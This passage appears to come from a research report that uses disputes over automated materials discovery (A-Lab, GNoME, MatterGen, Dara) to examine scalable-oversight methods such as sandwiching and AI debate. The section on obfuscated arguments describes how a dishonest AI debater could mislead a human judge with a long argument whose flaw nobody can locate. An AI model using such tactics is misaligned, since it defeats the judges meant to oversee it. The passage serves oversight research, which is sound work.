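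The A-Lab's critics could correct an oversight of the first kind by naming a known compound that the software had not tested. Naming one would not settle a disagreement about whether a disordered version of the target counts as a success.

### How the A-Lab fits the design

In the A-Lab case, the system is the laboratory, which chose recipes and made powders. The weak overseer is the automated XRD analysis, together with the readers who relied on it. The experts are crystallographers, including the outside critics and the A-Lab's own authors, who later refitted the patterns by hand.

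Szymanski and colleagues refitted some of the patterns by hand before publication, so the overseer had some expert help, and the published successes partly reflect the team's own judgement. This help would not be allowed in a strict sandwiching experiment.

Both scores also cover only powders that the software accepted. They measure how far a reader could trust a reported success, but not how often the software missed a target that was there.

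### Two grades for the same software

Szymanski and colleagues reported in their correction that the software had reached the right conclusion in 36 of 40 successes, or 90%. The other four were inconclusive, so the true figure could be higher. But the correction's test was easier than the original, which required the target to make up more than half of the powder.

Counting recipes instead of compounds also lowers the score. The original paper reported that 37% of 355 recipes (about 131) produced their target. The corrected paper reports 30% of 353 (about 106). If the re-analysis added no new successes, it upheld about 81% of the software's positive results. The recipe count matters because the A-Lab's search algorithm learned from each recipe's result.

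Leeman and colleagues found that one of 36 analyses (3%) was free of the four errors they listed. The score changes a great deal when their tally is used to answer narrower questions.

| Question | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does a good fit require the target, whether ordered or disordered? | A-Lab authors | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Was the published fit good enough to mean anything? | Critics | 18 of 36 (50%) |
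| Was the published analysis free of all four errors? | Critics | 1 of 36 (3%) |
| Was the product new when the paper came out? | Critics | 0 of 43 (0%) |

The 50% in the second row remains after every complaint about order and novelty is set aside. The dispute over disorder therefore explains much of the gap between 3% and 90%, but not all of it. Much of the rest arises because the critics graded the published fits, while the authors made new fits and graded the conclusions.

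The critics and the authors also graded partly different compounds, but this hardly affects the comparison. Of the 33 compounds that both graded, the critics cleared one and the authors upheld at least 29, since no more than four were inconclusive. The two grades therefore conflict on at least 28. An overseer that answered only "yes" or "no" for each compound could have satisfied both groups of experts on at most five.

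Averaging the two scores would give about 46%, which wouldn't be a useful measure for either group's question. For example, Leeman and colleagues think the A-Lab's MgTi₂NiO₆, an oxide of magnesium, titanium and nickel, was most likely a known compound with the structure of the mineral ilmenite, in which magnesium and nickel share sites. In their revised supplement, Szymanski and colleagues cite a 2005 study of that compound. If Leeman and colleagues are right, the software correctly reported an oxide with the intended composition, but the paper was wrong to present it as a new, ordered one. Scoring this result as half right would not show which part was correct and which was wrong.

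The grading rule can have a similar effect when only one team is involved. Di Gianluca and colleagues count a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. By that rule, three of their 34 attempts succeeded, or 9%. With the same measurements, a rule like the A-Lab's, which accepts known compounds and disordered versions, could count the six targets that formed a predicted structure and the ten that formed disordered relatives, or 16 of 34 (47%).

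### When the experts disagree

Sandwiching depends on the experts who grade at the end. Bowman and colleagues assume that these experts have all the skills the task needs and will grade in good faith, so their verdict can serve as the reference for everyone else's. The design has no step for deciding between two groups of experts who give opposite grades.

Neither group was an ideal grader, since the authors were grading their own work and the critics had only the published plots to work from. Nature's reviewers were more independent, but they did not publish a grade.

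The experts would have agreed more if they had graded composition, order and novelty separately. But no definition would settle a case like K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, where they disagree about whether the chromium entered the phosphate.

Researchers still treat the A-Lab's result differently. In November 2026, Di Gianluca and colleagues called its success rate disputed. A survey from the same month, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), gives the amended count of 36 compounds from 57 targets and uses the correction to decide which claims hold. That is reasonable for judging what the robots made, because the correction rests on the original measurements. But the amended count shouldn't be used to grade the analysis published in 2023, which the authors had to redo.

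The A-Lab's expert review was also unplanned. In sandwiching, the experimenters deliberately hold the experts back, and everyone knows that the overseer's verdict is provisional until the experts have graded it. The A-Lab's critics volunteered after Nature had published the verdict as a finding, and nothing guaranteed that anyone would check it. Critics are more likely to examine famous papers that look wrong, so the A-Lab's score is weak evidence of how automated XRD analysis performs elsewhere, even though the critics went through every success the paper claimed.

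### Dara, the rebuilt overseer

In a full sandwiching programme, the experimenters use the experts' grades to improve the oversight method, then try again. Something similar has happened at Berkeley. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) presents a new program for analysing diffraction patterns, which the A-Lab now uses. Gerbrand Ceder is among the program's developers, and *Chemistry of Materials* published the work in 2026.

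The A-Lab's original software chose one explanation of each pattern and then fitted it. Dara looks for every combination of known crystals that could explain the pattern. It collects the database structures made of the sample's elements, then removes duplicates and any structure calculated to lie more than 100 meV per atom above the convex hull. It builds combinations by adding one crystal at a time and runs a Rietveld refinement on each promising combination. It stops extending a combination when another crystal would improve the fit by less than 2%, or when the combination already has five crystals.

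To avoid refining thousands of hopeless candidates, Dara first compares peaks. It gives each candidate a score of

(M + W − 0.1A − 0.5E) / T,

where M is the total intensity of the peaks that match, and W that of peaks at the right angle whose heights differ by more than a factor of five. A is the intensity of measured peaks that the candidate lacks, E that of peaks the candidate predicts but the measurement lacks, and T the total measured intensity. A missing peak costs little because another ingredient may supply it. An extra peak costs five times as much because it usually means that the candidate's structure is wrong, for example because its atoms are ordered differently.

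The critics used the same reasoning against Mg₃NiO₄, whose predicted order required a peak that was missing. But the score would miss some cases of false order. In Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, ordering should make one peak about 1.8 times as high, so Dara would count the peak as a match for both the ordered and disordered structures, and only the later refinement could distinguish them.

Dara groups crystals whose patterns are nearly identical and reports all the combinations that fit about equally well. For one sample containing lithium, sodium, aluminium, silicon, cobalt and oxygen, it found four explanations with R_wp between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four had the same two main ingredients but differed in the third. It could have been quartz or any of several cobalt oxides, because each candidate had a strong peak near 36.5 degrees. Fei and colleagues recommend measuring the elements in such cases instead of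 trusting the lowest misfit.

Dara can also reveal a likely solid solution. After heating chromium oxide with manganese oxide, the team got a crystal whose repeating unit was 8.454 ångströms wide. Dara matched it to two known compounds, at 8.435 and 8.479 ångströms, in which manganese makes up a third and three fifths of the metal atoms. By Vegard's law, the sample's share should be about

1/3 + (8.454 − 8.435)/(8.479 − 8.435) × (3/5 − 1/3) ≈ 0.45,

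which is close to the half that the team had put in. The A-Lab's critics had used the same kind of calculation to identify the magnesium–nickel oxide.

### How well Dara works

Fei and colleagues compared Dara with Jade, a widely used commercial program, on two sets of 20 samples. They mixed the first set from known powders. The second set contained reaction products that the A-Lab had made from pairs of ingredients, and a human expert also analysed these.

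| Test | Dara | Jade | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mixtures, two-minute scan: all ingredients correct | 18 | 16 | not tested |
| Known mixtures, eight-minute scan: all ingredients correct | 20 | 18 | not tested |
| A-Lab products: all peaks explained | 15 | 7 | 16 |

The correct answers to the first test are known, and Dara did very well on it. But every ingredient was a common compound, so the test doesn't show whether Dara can help distinguish a new material from a known one.

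The second test is more realistic, but the correct answers aren't known. It counts the patterns in which every peak is explained, but a wrong combination of crystals can also explain every peak. The human expert had also seen Dara's suggestions, so their close agreement is less impressive. In a sandwiching experiment, the expert who sets the standard should not get help from the system being tested. In four of Dara's five failures the expert failed too, possibly because the samples contained crystals missing from the databases. In the fifth, Dara chose the wrong form of yttrium oxide because another ingredient had a small peak at the same angle.

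### How far Dara answers the critics

Dara automates much of the search for known materials that Leeman and colleagues had demanded. If a user adds the predicted structure to the list of candidates, Dara shows whether known crystals fit equally well. For Mg₃NiO₄, the critics pointed to a known disordered oxide, MgNiO₂, whose repeating unit is 0.3% smaller than the sample's. Dara lets a candidate stretch by up to 1%, so it should offer this compound or a close relative as an alternative. That would have given a user reason to doubt the discovery before announcing it.

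Placing rival explanations side by side also resembles Arnesen and colleagues' "double consultancy," which gave judges in their experiment most of the benefit of a debate.

However, Dara can only suggest crystals that are in its databases. It failed on a well-studied family of disordered battery materials made of lithium, manganese, titanium and oxygen because the ICSD has no reference structure for them. Some of the A-Lab's targets could cause the same problem. For a magnesium–nickel phosphate, Szymanski and colleagues now cite a 1991 report but list no database entry. Dara might still find a close relative of such a compound, but somebody would have to search the literature to learn that chemists had already made it. In *Decoding MOF structures from powder diffraction with generative AI*, Zhang and Li (2026) praise Dara for keeping ambiguity visible but name disordered materials among those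 it cannot identify with confidence.

Dara also leaves people to decide whether a compound is ordered or disordered. Fei and colleagues say that it is not meant for working out which elements occupy which sites. Measuring the elements won't help either, since an ordered compound and its disordered version can contain the same ones. Dara therefore only partly answers the critics' most common objection. It would stop a team from overlooking a known disordered version, but it can't show which version is in the sample.

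People could be left with too much work. By July 2025, Dara had processed 2,453 patterns, with a median of 89 seconds each. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reported in 2026 that the A-Lab works through experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but people still have to verify and interpret the results. If Dara returns several explanations for many patterns, a busy team may be tempted to accept the first on the list.

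In the test on A-Lab products, the team scored only Dara's top answer, so the result doesn't show whether the list of alternatives improves anyone's judgement. A sandwiching experiment could test this. Chemists without training in crystallography would judge ambiguous patterns, some with Dara's full list and some with only its top answer. Crystallographers who had not seen Dara's output would then grade the chemists' judgements, using further measurements and a definition of success that everyone had agreed on beforehand.

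## When a critique convinced non-experts and when it did not

Nobody polled editors or readers about the materials disputes, so the best evidence that a critique persuaded anyone is a later change in what people or institutions claimed. MatterGen has two rows in the table because critics challenged it during peer review and again after publication.

| Dispute | Decisive point | Could a non-expert check it? | Access to data | Reply | Who changed position | Time taken |
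|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | Chemists already knew disordered versions of many products | One missing peak, yes; most of the rest, no | Plots and structure files, but not the original measurements | LinkedIn posts, then a formal correction | The authors and Nature, on novelty | Nearly 26 months from publication |
| GNoME | Similar metals would probably share sites | No | The full list of predictions, but almost no powders | A statement to 404 Media | Nobody formally; one author later spoke more cautiously | Unsettled |
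| MatterGen, in review | Searching databases for a match does not establish novelty | No | The manuscript | A stricter novelty test and an experiment | The authors, then referee 3 | Settled before publication |
| MatterGen, after publication | The powder probably held more tantalum than the paper stated | Only the zero vibration setting | Original measurements and settings file | None known | Nobody so far | Unsettled since April 2026 |
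| MIT preprint | Whether the experiment took place | No | None | Only private messages to fellow students | Acemoglu, Autor and MIT | Just over four months from Elkan's email |

### Five possible conditions

Critiques that came down to one point anyone could check did not always work well. The missing peak for Mg₃NiO₄ did, but the count of radioactive elements in GNoME's list did not, because it barely touched DeepMind's main claim. The zero vibrations in MatterGen's settings file are just as easy to check and have drawn no known reply. MIT, by contrast, disowned the preprint without publishing any fact that outsiders could check. In the prime-counting game, the rules tie each small claim to the total, so one wrong number refutes the whole answer. Materials disputes have no such rule, and Mg₃NiO₄ was only one of 43 compounds.

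Sharing data did not bring agreement either. The MatterGen team shared the most data, and the argument over its powder is still unresolved. The quickest public verdict came in the dispute with no data. Open data did improve Juelsholt's critique, but someone still has to read a critique and act on it.

The cases only partly support the expectation that disputes about facts are easier to settle than disputes about definitions. The MIT case fits, because either a company ran the trial or it didn't. But the A-Lab team conceded most on a definition, withdrawing the word "novel" while keeping 36 of its successes, so it gave up little of its data. The amount of tantalum in MatterGen's powder is a question of fact, but it will stay open until somebody measures the sample again.

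The condition that best fits these cases is that someone had the duty and the power to rule on the critique. Nature could send the A-Lab's re-analysis to reviewers, MatterGen's editor could refuse to publish, and MIT could open an investigation. The critiques of GNoME and of MatterGen's powder appeared in journals with no authority over the papers they criticised. But power alone is not enough. Nature published the A-Lab, GNoME and MatterGen papers, and is known to have reopened the evidence only for the A-Lab's. Palgrave had written to the journal about that paper, and it is unclear whether anyone complained formally about the others.

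A dispute in economics shows that researchers can stay divided when nobody rules on a critique. In 2001 Daron Acemoglu, who later praised the MIT preprint, and two colleagues used death rates among early European settlers to estimate how much a country's institutions affect its income. In 2012 the economist Albouy objected that 36 of the 64 countries had been given death rates from other countries. The *American Economic Review* published the paper, the critique and a reply, and its editors took no side. Twelve years after the exchange, *Seeking Scientific Consensus* (Buchner, Rose and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 352 researchers, mostly economists. After reading summaries of all three papers, 51% leaned towards Albouy, 38% towards the original authors and 11% towards neither. Only about a tenth of the scholars invited took part, so the exact split is uncertain, but respondents clearly disagreed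 about who was right.

It also helps if the judge already knows the type of error. MatterGen's referee 3, for example, knew about disorder, though the referees did not use the same critique's points about solid solutions. This knowledge is not essential, since Nature acted on the A-Lab paper after critics explained an error that its peer review had let through.

The five conditions overlap too much for five episodes to separate their effects. The power to rule on a dispute is also a better explanation of what institutions did than of what readers believed, because a journal can correct a paper without persuading anyone who read the original.

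### How a novice can choose between experts

For most of each dispute, readers had no ruling on who was right. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson whose own opinions on the subject are no help can reasonably trust one of two rival experts more than the other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and track records.

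Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if laypeople can tell too. "This chart has no peak at 21.1 degrees" is exoteric, but the reason an ordered crystal would have a peak there is esoteric. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that a layperson can assess either the issue or the experts, and that Goldman chose the experts because they know so much more about the issue. Debate instead has the judge assess the issue, in the hope that the debaters can lead the judge from an esoteric claim to an exoteric one.

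A reader who cannot follow the arguments can still see whether each expert answers the other. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, Goldman takes that as a fallible sign that the first knows more. In 2024 this cue favoured the A-Lab's critics, whose detailed analysis had drawn only a defence on LinkedIn. It was right about novelty but less reliable about whether the robots had made their targets, since Nature later accepted 36 of them. It now favours Juelsholt, although parts of that critique are overstated. A claimant who seems to have no answer may still be working on one. Goldman trusts quick and fluent replies even less, because a practised debater can produce them without knowing more.

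Counting experts is also risky. Let X and Y stand for two experts endorsing a claim H. By Bayes' rule, hearing both multiplies the odds that H is true by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

Suppose each expert endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. One endorsement then doubles the odds that a claim is true, which raises an undecided reader's confidence in it from 50% to 67%. If a second expert judges independently and also endorses the claim, the reader's confidence rises to 80%. But if the second expert is just as likely to follow the first whether the claim is true or false, the second endorsement adds no evidence and the reader should stay at 67%.

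Acemoglu and Autor both relied on data from the same student, so false data would have misled them both even if neither copied the other. Articles that repeated DeepMind's wording about GNoME added even less evidence. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about experts who are not independent is not true in general. This objection does not change the calculation for the MIT case, because the two endorsements shared a source that could have been wrong.

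Credentials barely distinguished the two sides. The claimants worked at Berkeley, DeepMind and Microsoft, and the critics included professors at Princeton, University College London and UC Santa Barbara. In the MIT case, credentials were misleading because the supporters were experts in economics rather than materials science.

Bias was a better cue for judging the company announcements. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader who discounted DeepMind's phrase "technologically viable materials" because the company had an interest in the claim would have been right. Suspicion of bias would have helped readers of the MIT preprint less, because its two famous supporters were praising a result that went against some of their own views.

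Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only specialists can assess an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130 today, but on the day anyone in the street will be able to see whether it was right. Predictions about crystals are harder for non-experts to check. Even after a robot has made the powder, a specialist has to identify it, and specialists argued about the A-Lab's powders for two years. Readers could instead look at a critic's record. Palgrave doubted the A-Lab's novelty claim within days, and the authors withdrew it in January 2026. But MIT had disowned the preprint that Palgrave also doubted eight months earlier, so that preprint's readers could not have used the withdrawal to decide whether to trust him.

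### Flaws that nobody can locate

A critic who knows that an argument is wrong but cannot say where is much less useful to a judge. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), ran into this problem when people debated physics questions before human judges. They had found remedies for several other tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement and choosing its meaning later. To counter that trick, their rules for AI debaters let the opponent question a saved copy of the speaker, which has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved on to.

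They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. In these, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but only a few of the argument's many steps are flawed, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument, and the judge has trouble telling the two situations apart. Checking steps at random rarely helps. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 has a 2% chance of finding it.

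Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, and therefore has none at all. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors, so at least one of those claims must be false, but cannot tell which. In the prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half held the mistake. Here, the honest debater would have to be able to factor the number to know that, since about a thousand such answers would identify one of the primes. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that testing for factors is far easier than finding them, but they found no similar way to expose the dishonest argument in the physics debates.

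*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the opponent an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks one of Bob's probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from that subclaim. If her argument hides a flaw that neither of them can find, she can't tell which of Bob's probabilities is wrong, so on average she gains nothing by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can ensure this with about as much computation as Alice uses.

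Bob can also defeat a sound argument by giving many of its subclaims low probabilities, so the protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument. An argument is stable if its conclusion does not depend on small changes in those probabilities. The proof guarantees an honest Alice a win only if she can find a stable argument. A chain of 40 independent steps that must all be right is 67% likely to hold if each step is 99% likely, but only 30% likely if each step is 97% likely. A conclusion that needs only two of three independent measurements to be right stays above 99% in both cases.

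None of the materials disputes quite had the form of an obfuscated argument. The A-Lab's critics named the errors they saw in each compound, and Juelsholt pointed to one setting and one proportion. GNoME came closest, since there were good statistical reasons to think that many entries were falsely ordered, but for most of the list nobody could say which. Unlike the steps in a chain of reasoning, however, GNoME's entries do not depend on one another, so experts could estimate the share of errors from a large random sample. In the MIT case, outsiders could not locate the flaw, but if the author invented the data, he knew where it was.

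Obfuscated arguments may still be common in science. A chemist who suspects an error somewhere in a long analysis but cannot find it has little to publish, so such cases would seldom become public disputes.

Bob's role resembles that of the critics who rejected the claim that the A-Lab's tin pyrochlore was ordered, because they judged the claim unsupported without showing that it was false. The same dispute shows a drawback of the protocol, since the critics also doubted the order predicted for KNaTi₂(PO₅)₂, and that order may have been real.

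### Whether rebuttals change later citations

If critiques persuade scientists, we would expect them to cite the criticised paper less, or to cite the critique beside it. In 2011, Banobi, Branch and Hilborn looked for these effects in citations of seven fisheries papers that had appeared in Nature or Science and been rebutted by other researchers. The seven papers had 2,982 citations and their 24 rebuttals had 323, according to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice*. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on* (2011) reports that scientists cited the papers just as often after the rebuttals as before. Only 5% of the citations were critical, and some authors cited a rebuttal as though it agreed with the original.

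Seven papers from one field are a small sample, but larger studies have found a similar pattern. For *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024), Chen, Murray and colleagues collected more than 3,000 critical letters from Nature, Science, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and the Physical Review journals. They matched the criticised papers with similar uncriticised ones and compared how citations grew over the next three years. They found no significant difference, except in one group of physics journals, where citations to the criticised papers grew slightly more.

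*Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) examined 56 critical comments in the *American Economic Review*. The comments averaged seven citations a year, and the papers they criticised averaged 74. Citations of the criticised papers did not visibly drop, even when the comment raised serious problems, although the researchers judged this by looking at the trends, without a statistical test.

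Chen and colleagues think that when a critique doesn't change readers' minds, the main reason is that they never saw it, rather than that it failed to persuade them. In the general journals, only about 10% of the papers that cited a criticised article also cited the letter criticising it, and those papers tended to be closer to the article in subject. Non-experts are therefore the least likely to hear of a critique.

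Reading the critique also has a limited effect. On average, the economists in Buchner and colleagues' survey rated their familiarity with the 2001 paper at 74 out of 100 and with Albouy's critique at 42. After reading the summaries, 20% said they were less convinced by the original paper and 8% more convinced. Many had known about the dispute for years, so new readers might change their views more.

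Even formal warnings may come too late to affect how often a paper is cited. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes a study of 172 papers by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of them and attached some other notice to 79. Citations of these papers rose and fell much like those of the 70 with no notice. The notices appeared an average of five years after publication, when citations were usually at or near their peak. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was not convinced that the result would hold beyond one author's papers.

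Citations are also a rough measure of belief, since someone may cite the A-Lab paper for its robots and doubt its compounds. The A-Lab's correction had an advantage over a critical letter because Szymanski and colleagues changed the article itself, in both its web and PDF versions. They also supplied an annotated copy that marks the changes. New readers now see the weaker claim even if they don't know that anyone objected, whereas the critiques of GNoME and of MatterGen's powder reach only people who look for them.

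All three materials critiques appeared in specialist journals. That may have helped them with chemists, because Banobi and co-workers found that rebuttals outside Nature and Science did better. Those rebuttals were also longer, averaging 7.2 pages against 1.7 for rebuttals in Nature and Science. A journalist or policy adviser is unlikely to come across either kind.

### Where the analogy fails

The materials critics' good record on novelty is little guide to how often a critique of an ordinary paper would be right, because these outside chemists chose their own targets. In an experiment, the researchers choose the questions and know how many wrong answers the judges will hear. Papers that get more attention also seem to attract more criticism in general. In PNAS, Chen and colleagues found that papers with critical letters ranked, on average, at the 68th percentile of the journal for citations.

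The two sides' interests were not directly opposed either. A debater gains only if the opponent loses, but Leeman and colleagues praised the A-Lab's robots, and the A-Lab's developers went on to build better software. Critics have also cooperated with claimants in research on debate itself. An earlier version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability, and the three researchers who found and fixed it are now among the paper's six authors. Such cooperation helps science, but a critic who hopes to work with the claimant, or fears offending a powerful one, may press less hard than a debater would.

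Every debater in Michael and colleagues' experiment had the same space, but the sides in the materials disputes did not respond on equal terms. DeepMind answered a journal article with a statement to a news site, the MatterGen team has given no known answer to Juelsholt, and the A-Lab team took two years to reply and then had the last word. The *American Economic Review* has firm rules for such exchanges, but it also treats the sides unequally. It asks the criticised author to referee the comment before publication, and Ankel-Peters and colleagues found that 37 of the 56 comments also received a published reply.

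A judge in an experiment has to deliver a verdict, but an editor can leave a dispute unresolved and a reader can read only the headline. Nobody knows how many mistaken discoveries went unchallenged or how many sound critiques journals rejected, and Chen and colleagues had no data on rejected letters. We therefore cannot calculate how often a real flaw leads to a convincing critique, which is what a supporter of debate would most want to know.

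These are good reasons not to treat the disputes as data on how accurate debate is, but the disputes are still worth considering because they include behaviour that the laboratory tasks leave out. The A-Lab team could refit its patterns, and could give up one word of its claim while keeping most of the rest, whereas debaters arguing about a short story can do neither. MIT could start its own inquiry instead of having to choose between two arguments. Referee 3 used an objection from one dispute to improve another paper before publication. Carro and colleagues' judges could not do this because each took part in only one session.
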